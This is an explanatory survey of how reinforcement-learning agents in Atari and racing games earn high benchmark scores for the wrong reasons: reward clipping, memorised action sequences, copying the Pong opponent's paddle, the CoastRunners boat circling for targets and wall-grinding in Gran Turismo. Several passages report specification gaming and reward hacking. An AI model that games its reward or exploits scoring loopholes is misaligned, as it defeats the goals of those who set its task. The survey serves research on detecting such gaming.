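In a game with whole-number scores, every gain becomes +1 and every loss becomes −1. The agent then learns to score as often as possible, regardless of how many points it gets each time.

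In Bowling, agents trained with clipped rewards learn to avoid strikes and spares and to knock down a few pins at a time. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that the best possible play, a run of strikes, leads to a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Two throws that knock down one pin each earn 2. Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN both averaged 29.92 points, about three for each of the ten frames. Random play averages 23.48 and the human tester 160.7, so both agents have an HNS of about 5%.

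The problem shows up here as a low HNS, because the benchmark counts full points while the agent trained on clipped ones. Clipping can also do harm where the HNS is high. In Kangaroo, reaching the next level may bring a larger reward than the first level does, but clipping makes the two equal, so the agent has less reason to move on.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and their agents had the opposite bias. They pursued large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the valuable mothership every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear to kill them for points as they arrived. It could not tell when the invincibility had run out.

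Toromanoff and colleagues suggest two alternatives to clipping. One compresses large values with a reversible function, so 300 points still count for more than 1 point. The other rescales the agent's learning targets during training. Either should make strikes worthwhile again in Bowling, but neither would stop an agent from exploiting a bug that produces points.

### Memorized sequences and sticky actions

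The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and the emulator copies this. In almost every game, an episode starts from the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always leads to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence and replaying it, without using the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered in a tree and records how many points each branch led to. It then follows the best branch so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, trying a branch once is enough to know how many points it yields. In an earlier test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

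The remedy is sticky actions. At every frame, there is a fixed probability p that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one:

$$\text{executed action}_t = \begin{cases} \text{the agent's choice} & \text{with probability } 1 - p \\ \text{executed action}_{t-1} & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues set p to 0.25. A change of action then takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so a memorized sequence with k changes runs exactly as recorded with probability 0.75^k. That is about 6% for ten changes and about three in ten trillion for a hundred. After the first slip, the remaining button presses no longer fit what is happening in the game.

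Sticky actions barely affect an agent that responds to the screen, because the average delay is only p/(1 − p), or a third of a frame, and the agent can see the result and adjust. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions. The random scores in the table come from Toromanoff and colleagues.

| Game | Random play | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
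|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 269 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 414 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 88 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scores about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, its human-normalized score is about 85%, against 35% for DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's score falls to roughly the level of random play in all five games, while DQN's drops by at most 11%.

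Researchers had earlier tried to discourage memorization by starting each episode with a random number of idle steps, as Mnih and colleagues did with DQN. This is a weaker test, because the game is still deterministic after the start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with these random starts, and that in Freeway the idle steps have no effect. The random starts did show that the bug-finding agent in Q\*bert was unreliable, but only to readers who looked beyond the average score.

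### What better evaluation settings have removed

Sticky actions have clearly dealt with only one of these problems, pure memorization, and only where researchers switch them on. SABER requires them in both training and testing. Researchers disagreed about requiring them in training in 2019, after the agent Go-Explore set a record in Montezuma's Revenge, a labyrinth exploration game, by training without randomness. Its developers wanted separate benchmarks for training with and without random events. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred the same conditions in training and testing because they considered this closer to realistic tasks.

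Sticky actions may also make some bugs harder to exploit. Machado and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit bugs in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and sticky actions would often disrupt that timing. It is unclear whether this applies to the million-point bug. With sticky actions on, Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN averaged only 26,172 and 18,736 points in Q\*bert, but they learn differently from an evolution strategy and may never have found the bug.

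Sticky actions don't prevent reward loops, because an agent that watches the screen can correct a late move and carry on. Toromanoff and colleagues used sticky actions in all their experiments and still found the loops. SABER's five-minute limit on play without reward doesn't stop them either, because a looping agent keeps collecting rewards.

A newer rule for ending episodes may make deliberate deaths more attractive. Mnih and colleagues ended DQN's training episodes whenever it lost a life, so nothing after a death could count in its favor. Under that rule, an agent would gain nothing from winning back a life in Q\*bert or replaying Level 1 in Road Runner. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, because the life signal is extra information about a particular game and can even hurt performance. SABER follows the same recommendation, which means that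 points scored after a death now count, including those from exploits that depend on dying. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had also let training episodes continue across lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning several of them.

In Video Pinball, the agent's nudging stays within the rules Atari programmed, and no setting addresses it. Researchers could stop the nudging by lowering the tilt threshold, but they would then be testing agents on a different game.

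SABER averages scores over 100 training episodes, which can hide a split like the one in Q\*bert just as averaging over 30 can. Researchers could easily reveal the split by also reporting how often the agent beats the tester. For the Q\*bert agent with an HNS of 1,983%, that would be about eight episodes in 30, or 27%.

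## Agents that play normally but rely on the wrong cue

Replays of the Q\*bert agent show it hopping about without ever starting the next level. Other agents look normal on replay because they move to the right place at the right time and score well, but they respond to a cue that merely accompanies the right action. The clearest known case comes from Pong, one of the simplest games in the Atari set.

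### Copying the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down to return a ball, and a computer opponent controls the left-hand one. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used agents whose decisions a person can read, and found that a trained agent may be tracking something else when it appears to track the ball.

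In these agents, software first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas then use this list to calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small neural network learns to choose actions from those numbers. After training the network, the researchers converted it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. When they followed the tree's path for a Pong screen, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

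The strategy works because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball's height, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights every ten frames over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that copies the opponent's height therefore ends up level with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may even be the easier of the two to follow. Training can't correct the mistake, because following the ball and following the paddle lead to nearly the same movements and the same rewards. (A random player held the agent's paddle during these recordings. Against a good player, whose steep shots leave the opponent behind, the correlation may be lower.)

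To check their reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on two altered versions of the game. In the first, the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play. This result fits the researchers' reading, but a screen with a missing paddle is also unlike anything in training, so the unfamiliar image alone may explain the drop.

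The second version, LazyEnemy, is a better test because every object is present and looks normal. After returning the ball, the opponent stays still while the ball crosses to the agent's side. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but an agent that copies the opponent has no movement to follow when it needs to reach the ball.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* includes LazyEnemy scores for agents trained with different algorithms, including PPO, a widely used method that improves the policy in small steps, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel. The human-normalized scores below use −20.7 as the score for random play and 14.6 as the professional tester's score.

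| Agent | Normal Pong | HNS | LazyEnemy | HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | 112% | −15 | 16% |
| PPO | 18 | 110% | −15 | 16% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 84% | 6 | 76% |

IMPALA has the lowest HNS of the three agents in the normal game and is the only one that isn't superhuman, but in LazyEnemy it leads the other two by 21 points. So agents don't inevitably learn the shortcut, and the two with the higher normal-game scores lost the most when the cue froze.

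The readable agents can also be repaired directly. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which then had no paddle to copy. These agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. In normal Pong they averaged 17.5 points (an HNS of 108%), compared with 17.2 (107%) for agents that still had access to the opponent's position. A reader therefore cannot tell from HNS which agents would collapse when the opponent disappears.

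The correlation between a cue and the right action at which an agent starts relying on the cue probably varies by task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning chose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt, but this largely stopped when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. In Pong, the correlation between the opponent's position and the right action is far above that level.

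### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

Most agents don't have a readable decision tree, so researchers often use heatmaps, which color each pixel by how much it contributed to a decision. Lapuschkin and colleagues make theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

A neural network is a stack of layers, and its last layer produces numbers such as the expected reward for each action. LRP takes one of these numbers and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, and continues down to the pixels. The rule for one step is

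$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}} R_j$$

where R is a neuron's relevance and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j in the layer above. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons. They get 6 and 2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up its shares. Nothing is lost on the way down, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the number that the method started from.

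Heatmaps can show that an agent is learning sensibly. Lapuschkin and colleagues made them at successive stages of training in Breakout and averaged the results over six runs. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and finally the corners of the wall, where the agent digs its tunnels.

Heatmaps can also show that a model gets good results for bad reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognized horses about as well as its competitors. Its heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner of some photographs, where a small tag named the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's confidence score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classification changed from "car" to "horse".

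Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that shows up only across hundreds of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically:

1. Make a heatmap for every image or game screen of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, so that a computer can compare them quickly.
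3. Group the heatmaps by similarity with a method called spectral clustering.
4. Look for large gaps in a list of numbers that the clustering produces (its eigenvalues). A large gap suggests that the groups are truly distinct.
5. Have a person inspect the few groups that result.

SpRAy found four groups for the horse classifier. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, in upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

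SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in a neural network that had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers padded the others at the borders. The padding on airplane images was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognize airplanes. The team had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this.

### Why the Pong heatmaps look reassuring

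Delfosse and colleagues made similar importance maps for PPO and DQN agents in Pong. The agents could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden, even though the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as they should for a good player. Such a player needs the ball to know where to go, its own paddle to know where it is, and the opponent's paddle to aim a shot past it.

A heatmap shows which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. An agent that watches the opponent to find a gap and one that watches the opponent to find the ball can both produce a bright spot on the left-hand paddle. They differ in how they relate the objects to each other, which a map of single pixels can't show. SpRAy is unlikely to help here because it sorts heatmaps and would group agents whose heatmaps are similar.

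In the successful cases above, the heatmaps looked visibly wrong. They showed relevance in an irrelevant place (the source tag) or none where one would expect it (the flippers that the Video Pinball agent never used). In Pong, the heatmap looks normal. Even with the horses, the heatmap only raised a suspicion, and cutting and pasting the tag confirmed it. LazyEnemy is the equivalent test in Pong, because it changes the suspected cue but not the real reason for the action.

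### HackAtari and the simplification test

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends this approach from Pong to 17 games. Researchers usually test whether an agent can adapt by making its task harder, but people also do worse on harder tasks, so a drop in score is difficult to interpret. A simplification test instead runs the trained agent on an easier version of the game, without further training. A player who understands the game should do at least as well as before.

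The study's easier versions come from HackAtari, a set of modified games. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold things like the positions of objects while a game runs. HackAtari overwrites selected bytes during play. For example, if it keeps the opponent's position constant, the opponent's paddle stands still and the rest of the game runs as usual.

HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory, so it mostly disables parts of the game, as Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) explain in *JAXtari*. In Kangaroo, it can stop the monkeys from appearing but can't move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program. JAXtari avoids this limit by rewriting the games from scratch, with rules that researchers can edit directly.

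The HackAtari study includes agents that learn from pixels, such as DQN, PPO and IMPALA, and object-based agents that receive information about the objects on the screen. The researchers also had people play the original and simplified versions of 15 games. People did better on the simplified versions of 13 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

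People improved on every simplified game except Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, and they did worse on Ms. Pac-Man. Object-based agents dropped less than pixel-based ones. IMPALA's performance also dropped, but its average score stayed above the human baseline even in the simplified games. It would still count as superhuman by the usual convention, so someone who looked only at its average HNS on those games could miss the problem.

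### What the human players settle

In 13 of the 15 games, the human results mainly serve to rule out the explanation that the "easier" games are actually harder. If people had also lost half their points on most of the games, the agents' drops would be weak evidence of how agents differ from people.

The size of the human improvement is less certain. Participants always played the original version first, so some of their gain may come from practice. A sample of the description screen they saw before playing also mentions the modification, while the agents got no warning. Many of the human averages have wide, overlapping margins of error. The number of participants is also unclear, because the paper's appendix says 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text says 134.

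Pong shows how much initial performance matters. The participants lost heavily in both versions, averaging −15.2 in the original and −12.2 in the simplified one. On the professional tester's scale, their HNS rose from about 16% to 24%. After its collapse, DQN still played about as well as the participants had in the original, and IMPALA in LazyEnemy scored 18 points higher than their average in the simplified version.

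Comparing relative changes makes the contrast look larger. One common measure is the share of performance that a player retains,

$$\text{retained performance} = \frac{\text{score in the variant} - \text{lowest possible score}}{\text{score in the original} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21. Measured from that minimum, DQN retains 6 of its 40 points, or 15%, and IMPALA retains 90%. The participants gain only three points, but this raises their score to 152% of its original value on the same measure. DQN could not have matched that percentage because it started only two points short of the maximum of 21. This ceiling explains why the best agents didn't improve, but not why DQN lost 34 points.

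The human results show that people who had played the original game, and probably knew what had changed, could still earn the points, but not why the agents failed to. People have also spent their lives seeing objects in different colors and places, so they could cope with a modified game even if they had learned no more about the original than the agents had.

### A wrong cue or an unfamiliar screen

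The HackAtari study treats the drops as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. In some games, other explanations fit at least as well.

When a modification changed only the colors in Boxing, every pixel-based agent fell to about zero points or below. The PPO agents in Delfosse and colleagues' 2024 work average about 90 points in normal Boxing, an HNS of more than 2,000%. The agents may have been responding to the right object, the other boxer, and failed to recognize it in a new color, so the drop doesn't point to a shortcut like the one in Pong. This is a serious weakness that a person wouldn't have, but it is a failure of perception rather than a wrong reason for acting.

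Work on JAXtari makes this explanation more plausible. Its developers wanted their rewritten games to play like the originals, and agents trained on either set learn at similar rates and even find the same loopholes in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. Yet small differences in implementation are enough to break a policy moved from one set to the other, even though nobody removed a misleading cue. The developers describe performance changes on modified games as a "proxy" for generalization, which is more cautious than concluding that agents rely on shortcuts.

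How an agent receives positions also matters. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of the same network on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received its position relative to the player's character. In Asterix, the second agent receives the same position for a cauldron five pixels to the player's right wherever the two are on the screen, while the first has to learn the right response separately for each location.

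On the HackAtari variants, the agent given screen positions lost 30% of its score, while the agent given relative positions lost only 4%. Both received information about the same objects and were trained the same way, so a large part of the first agent's drop must come from how its input represents the scene. It may have been attending to all the right objects. The agent given relative positions also played the original games better, with an interquartile mean HNS of 110% against 54%, so in this comparison the higher-scoring agent was also more robust to changes in the games.

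An average drop of 4% doesn't prove that relative positions remove shortcuts, though. In Pong, the copying agent needs to know how far the opponent is above or below its own paddle, and this kind of input supplies that distance directly. A list of objects doesn't prevent shortcuts in general either, since the agents whose decision trees exposed the Pong problem were also object-based.

Some scores may drop because the modified game removes a source of points, rather than because the agent relies on the wrong cue. The HackAtari versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest remove enemies that are worth points. Delfosse and colleagues had found that Kangaroo agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more than climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo. Without the monkeys, such an agent loses those points even if it sees and understands the screen perfectly. The test still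 shows that the agent never learned to finish the level, but this is a degenerate strategy that a replay would also have shown.

Pong remains the strongest case for a true shortcut because several independent lines of evidence agree. The decision tree shows the agent using the distance between the paddles, the measured correlation explains why this works, scores collapse when the correlation breaks, and an agent trained without the opponent's position can still play when the opponent is hidden. Even LazyEnemy doesn't fully isolate the shortcut, because a motionless opponent far from the ball's height is rare in training, so an agent could lose either because it copies the opponent or because the unfamiliar situation confuses it.

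Researchers can distinguish copying from confusion by recording where the paddle goes. A copying agent should move level with the frozen opponent and miss the ball in a predictable direction, while a confused agent could miss in any direction. The Ferrari test worked similarly, since the pasted tag produced the specific error "horse". Researchers can also test a change that looks just as unfamiliar but leaves the suspected cue intact. If agents still play well after that change but fail when the cue is altered, novelty alone can't explain the failure.

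A simplification test only makes the game easier. It doesn't require an opponent looking for weaknesses, unlike the specially prepared positions that defeat strong Go programs.

### Weak models of the ball behind strong Pong scores

Lu and colleagues found a different hidden fault in strong Pong agents. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from past screens and actions, and then practice inside its predictions. An agent that wins at Pong this way has not necessarily learned how the ball moves.

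Lu and colleagues trained five such agents, froze their world models and let a separately trained PPO policy choose the actions. In one model the ball vanished, and in another it reversed direction for no reason. In others, the player's paddle disappeared, the ball bounced wrongly, or the paddle stopped responding to commands. None of this was apparent when each agent's own policy chose the actions, because the model and the policy had developed together.

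The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. They reported its average score next to the original agent's.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents beat the professional tester's score of 14.6 in Pong, but no new policy trained in their frozen models learned to win. DreamerV3 never played Pong well, so its result is weaker evidence of the gap. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the exact figures could change with another run. But the pattern holds across 26 Atari games. For each of the four agents tested, policies trained in its frozen model did worse than the original agent in at least 22 games.

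One likely reason is that the ball occupies very few pixels, so mistakes about it add little to the training error of a network that predicts whole screens. When Lu and colleagues gave errors around the ball extra weight in training, policies trained inside the models improved by about 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs, though all remained far from the maximum score of 21. A second possibility is that an agent can manage without a reliable model if the one it has is roughly right about the situations it currently meets and keeps updating. Freezing the models partway through training gave this idea mixed support. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse afterwards, TWISTER showed a weaker effect, and Simulus did not get worse.

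An agent can have a faulty world model without relying on the wrong cue. The original agents earned their scores in the real game, where the ball doesn't vanish, and their policies may respond to the ball correctly even though their models predict it badly. Lu and colleagues did not separate the ball's height from the opponent's, so their results don't show whether these agents copy the opponent's paddle. Running the original agents on LazyEnemy would be an easy way to find out.

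## Racing games: target points, wall contact and lap times

Researchers have scored racing agents by points, by progress along the course and by lap time. An agent can collect points without racing, and it can make progress by scraping along a wall. A record lap time is much harder to get without driving well, but it does not show whether the agent drove as people do or how it would treat other cars.

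### Target points in CoastRunners

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route, and they get no points for moving along the course. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company had assumed a high score would go with finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning agents play racing games.

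The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it never finished the race. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI gives no score for random play, but if R lies anywhere from zero up to the human score H, then

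$$\text{HNS} = 100\% \times \frac{1.2H - R}{H - R} \geq 120\%$$

The agent is therefore superhuman at CoastRunners by the usual convention. Its loop resembles the ones in Bank Heist and Kangaroo but distorts the benchmark more, because looping in the lagoon earns more points than anyone can get by completing the course normally. A boat that raced perfectly would rank below one that never finished. Counting finished races would have revealed the problem immediately.

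Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the target points as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to guide an agent toward the real goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each reward equals the change in some quantity that depends only on the agent's current situation. Target points don't have this form, because the boat can return to the same place and keep the points it earned along the way.

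### Course progress and the wall penalty

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained agents to drive alone in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation racing simulator known for its realistic physics. At every step, they projected the car's position onto the track's center line and rewarded the distance gained since the previous step. A car that circles back to where it started loses the reward it had gained, so driving in circles earns nothing overall. Lap time would have been an awkward training reward because it arrives only once a lap, and it is hard to tell which of the many actions before it helped.

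Agents rewarded only for progress did not brake for sharp curves and instead ground along the walls. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to the discounting of later rewards. For one of their cars, a reward counted 98.2% as much with each step of delay, at ten steps a second, so a meter gained five seconds from now was worth only about 40% of a meter gained immediately. Braking gives up meters now for meters later, so discounting makes it look worse than it is.

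A fixed penalty for touching a wall did not solve the problem. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact, much like the agents that never serve in Tennis. What worked was a penalty that grows with the car's kinetic energy:

$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1}) - \begin{cases} c_w \lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert^2 & \text{if the car is touching a wall} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

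Here p is the car's progress along the center line, **v** is its velocity and c_w is a constant that sets the penalty's strength (0.0005 in their experiments). The penalty for touching a wall at 200 km/h is 16 times the penalty at 50 km/h. This probably helps because an agent that is still learning loses little reward when it bumps into walls slowly, but loses a lot when it takes a fast corner without braking and hits the wall.

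It is less clear whether a ranking by lap time would have caught the wall-grinding. If discounting is the whole explanation, these agents were slow and their lap times would have shown it. But *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Imamura, Seno and colleagues, 2021) uses the same penalty and explains it as a way to stop the agent from saving time by hitting walls. In a simulator, hitting a wall can be a convenient way to turn because it doesn't wreck the car as it would in real life. Fuchs and colleagues give no lap times for the agents that ground along the walls, so we can't tell from their paper whether those agents were slow. Later Gran Turismo researchers kept a wall penalty and added another for cutting corners.

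### A record lap on a familiar line

With the wall penalty in place, the agent of Fuchs and colleagues lapped the track in 1:15.913 in an Audi TT Cup. The fastest of 52,303 entrants in an online competition with the same car and track took 1:16.062, and the median player took 1:22.300. The agent also beat the fastest human by 0.04 seconds in a slower car and by 0.62 seconds on a harder track. These players are a far stronger human baseline than the Atari tester, who had two hours of practice. They ranged from beginners to World Cup contenders, and each time was a personal best.

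Racing drivers usually enter a corner from the outside of the track, cut to the inside and move back out, because the wider arc lets them carry more speed. The agent learned to do the same without seeing any human driving. Fuchs and colleagues describe its lines as qualitatively similar to those of the best human players, but say it braked later and took corners slightly faster.

The agent's lap times were much more consistent than an expert human's. Over ten consecutive laps, they had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, compared with 480 milliseconds for an invited driver from the top 1% of players. The driver's standard deviation was more than three times the agent's winning margin over the fastest human, so comparing best laps understates the agent's advantage on an ordinary lap. Another expert player, with times in the top 0.4%, said that the agent drove very aggressively and that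 he could technically follow the same path, but would touch the wall in 999 out of 1,000 attempts.

Fuchs and colleagues tried to rule out one unfair advantage. A person has to turn a physical wheel, while a program can change the steering angle by any amount at once. They estimated how far a person could move a common gaming wheel and its pedals within one frame, a sixtieth of a second, and held the agent to those limits in the test: 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) of steering and 80% of the throttle or brake range. The limits had no significant effect on lap times, so superhuman hand speed doesn't explain the result. (Researchers have capped action rates in StarCraft for similar reasons.)

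The researchers let the agent keep its faster reaction time of about 4 milliseconds, compared with roughly 200 for a person. They argued that slow reactions are part of being human and not part of the challenge of racing. When they delayed the trained agent's responses by 50 milliseconds, it lost 0.3 seconds but would still have placed among the ten fastest humans. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, it often hit the edge of the track and lost more than six seconds.

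The agent in that experiment had never practiced with a delay, so the result may overstate how much fast reactions matter. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) retrained their own agent on one track with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and it still set superhuman lap times with each delay. An agent can evidently learn to plan around a delay similar to human reaction time, at least when it drives alone on a track it knows.

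The agent also set its record with only one combination of car and track. When Fuchs and colleagues put their fastest agent on a different track, it got stuck in a hairpin and could not finish the lap. When they gave the car more grip, the agent misjudged two curves and lost 0.1 seconds, although the extra grip should have made it faster. A person who had beaten 52,000 competitors would probably cope with both changes. The lap time fairly measures performance on the original track, but it doesn't support a broader claim that the agent drives better than people.

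### Lines that differ from people's

Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent that drives using a 64-by-64-pixel image of the road and measurements such as the car's speed and acceleration. It has no map of the track while driving. They tested it in Gran Turismo 7 on three tracks, against more than 130,000 people on each. It beat the fastest human in 94.0% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% at Tokyo and all of them at Spa.

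This agent often drives much closer to the edge of the track than the fastest human does. In one chicane (a quick pair of opposite bends) at Monza, it slowed down only 16.5% as much as the human and gained 0.24 seconds, though it was slower than the human in some other places. Its steering could change by at most 3 degrees per decision, ten times a second, or 30 degrees a second. The figure for the 2020 agent was about 100, so if the two papers measure the same angle, freer steering is unlikely to explain the unusual lines. The agent also didn't get them by cutting corners freely, since the training reward penalized having three or more tires outside the track limits.

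These comparisons are too limited to show that the 2020 agent drove like a person and the 2024 agent did not. They involved different cars, tracks and versions of the game. Each relied largely on looking at the paths in selected corners and used only one human's fastest lap, though another fast driver might take yet another line.

Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the Toyota Research Institute made a more careful comparison in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*. Their agent drove a simulated Lexus race car at Fuji Speedway with four different vehicle set-ups, and a professional driver did the same in a simulator he knew well. The agent was faster with every set-up, by 1.06 to 2.23 seconds a lap. It drove nearer the inside edge in the later part of the lap, which shortened the distance but made it slow down more in each corner.

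The team then tried to make the agent drive more like the professional, in two ways. One was to train it to choose the same steering and pedal inputs as he did in the situations he had been in. The other was to penalize it for leaving his path:

$$R_{\text{path}} = -\frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\max(\sigma, \sigma_{\min})^2}$$

Here y is the car's sideways position at some point on the track, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human's position there over several laps. Being half a meter off counts much more where the human always drives in the same place than where he varies. The table gives averages over the four set-ups. A closer match to the human gives higher values in the inputs column and lower values in the path column.

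| Training | Similarity of inputs | Deviation from path | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −5.88 | 85,804 | 96.69 |
| With input imitation | 4.62 | 86,405 | 96.75 |
| With path penalty | −1.09 | 508 | 96.42 |
| With both | 4.91 | 2,842 | 96.54 |

Imitating the human's inputs did not make the agent's path more like the human's. An agent can choose the same inputs as the human at every point the human visited and still follow a different path when it drives by itself. "Drives like a person" can therefore mean at least two things, choosing similar inputs or following a similar path, and an agent can do one without the other.

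Penalizing the agent for straying from the professional's path made it slightly faster, even though the penalty can only subtract from the reward. Subosits and colleagues conclude that the human's line was slightly better than the one the agent had found. So an agent can take an unusual line and beat a professional for some other reason. The professional's best laps averaged 98.35 seconds over the four set-ups, and the agent beat him by about 1.9 seconds when it kept close to his path. Most of its advantage must have come from how precisely it controlled the car's speed. This is only one driver in one simulator, though, and he had far less practice with the altered cars than the agent did.

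In other cases, people have learned from an agent's line. Wurman and colleagues let three top Gran Turismo players race against a "ghost" (a replay) of their agent, GT Sophy. Igor Fraga said that it carried more speed into corners on a type of line that players had never realized was possible. Valerio Gallo then improved his best lap on one of the tracks from 114.466 seconds to 114.181, beating the 114.249 that GT Sophy had set against him. Extra practice may explain some of the improvement, but the line was clearly within human reach. This differs from the path that the expert in 2020 thought he could complete once in a thousand attempts.

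A fast vision-based agent can still depend on things that a human driver would ignore. The agent of Vasco and colleagues could not complete a lap at Monza when the time of day, and with it the light and clouds, differed from its training. It also paid attention to the rear-view mirror although there were no other cars, apparently because the view behind helped it work out where it was. The mirror was not essential, since an agent trained with it blacked out still set superhuman times. The lighting clearly mattered more, but this dependence could not be detected from the record lap times.

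### Contact and sportsmanship

Driving alone removes one of the hardest parts of racing, which is passing and blocking other cars without causing accidents. Human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty. A small accidental bump is usually acceptable, but it may not be in a fast corner. The rules are ambiguous, and stewards consider circumstances such as what happened to the other car afterwards.

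Wurman and colleagues had to penalize unfair contact in GT Sophy's training reward, but the game recorded only that two cars had touched, not whose fault it was. They first tried to assign blame automatically, but as they refined the rules, stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive. They settled on penalizing any collision regardless of fault, with extra penalties for contact that stewards would probably find unacceptable, such as hitting another car from behind. A much larger penalty for every collision would have made the agent timid.

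GT Sophy's passing reward increased as it gained ground on a nearby car and decreased by the same amount as that car regained the ground. Without the penalty, an agent could, much like the boat in the lagoon, have kept earning reward by repeatedly falling back and overtaking.

GT Sophy's training opponents also affected its behavior. When it practiced only against copies of itself, it never met a driver who braked a fraction of a second early, as people sometimes do, so it was likely to run into the back of a driver who did. Practicing only against the game's slower built-in drivers made it too aggressive. The final version trained against a mixture of opponents.

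Training produced thousands of saved versions of the agent, each with slightly different skills. The team filtered them by lap time, time off the course and collisions, tested them in important racing situations, and had a committee review the results and videos. Test drivers then raced the finalists and reported on how they behaved, all before the agent's first official race. The team might have chosen a different version if it had selected only for finishing first.

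In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. After changes to its training, GT Sophy won a rematch in October by 104 to 52. The points depended on finishing positions, so contact counted only indirectly, when a penalty slowed a car down. In the last race, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Those are too few incidents to say who drove more fairly. GT Sophy also showed a tactical weakness by passing at the first opportunity, even when this left the other car enough room to pass it back on the same straight.

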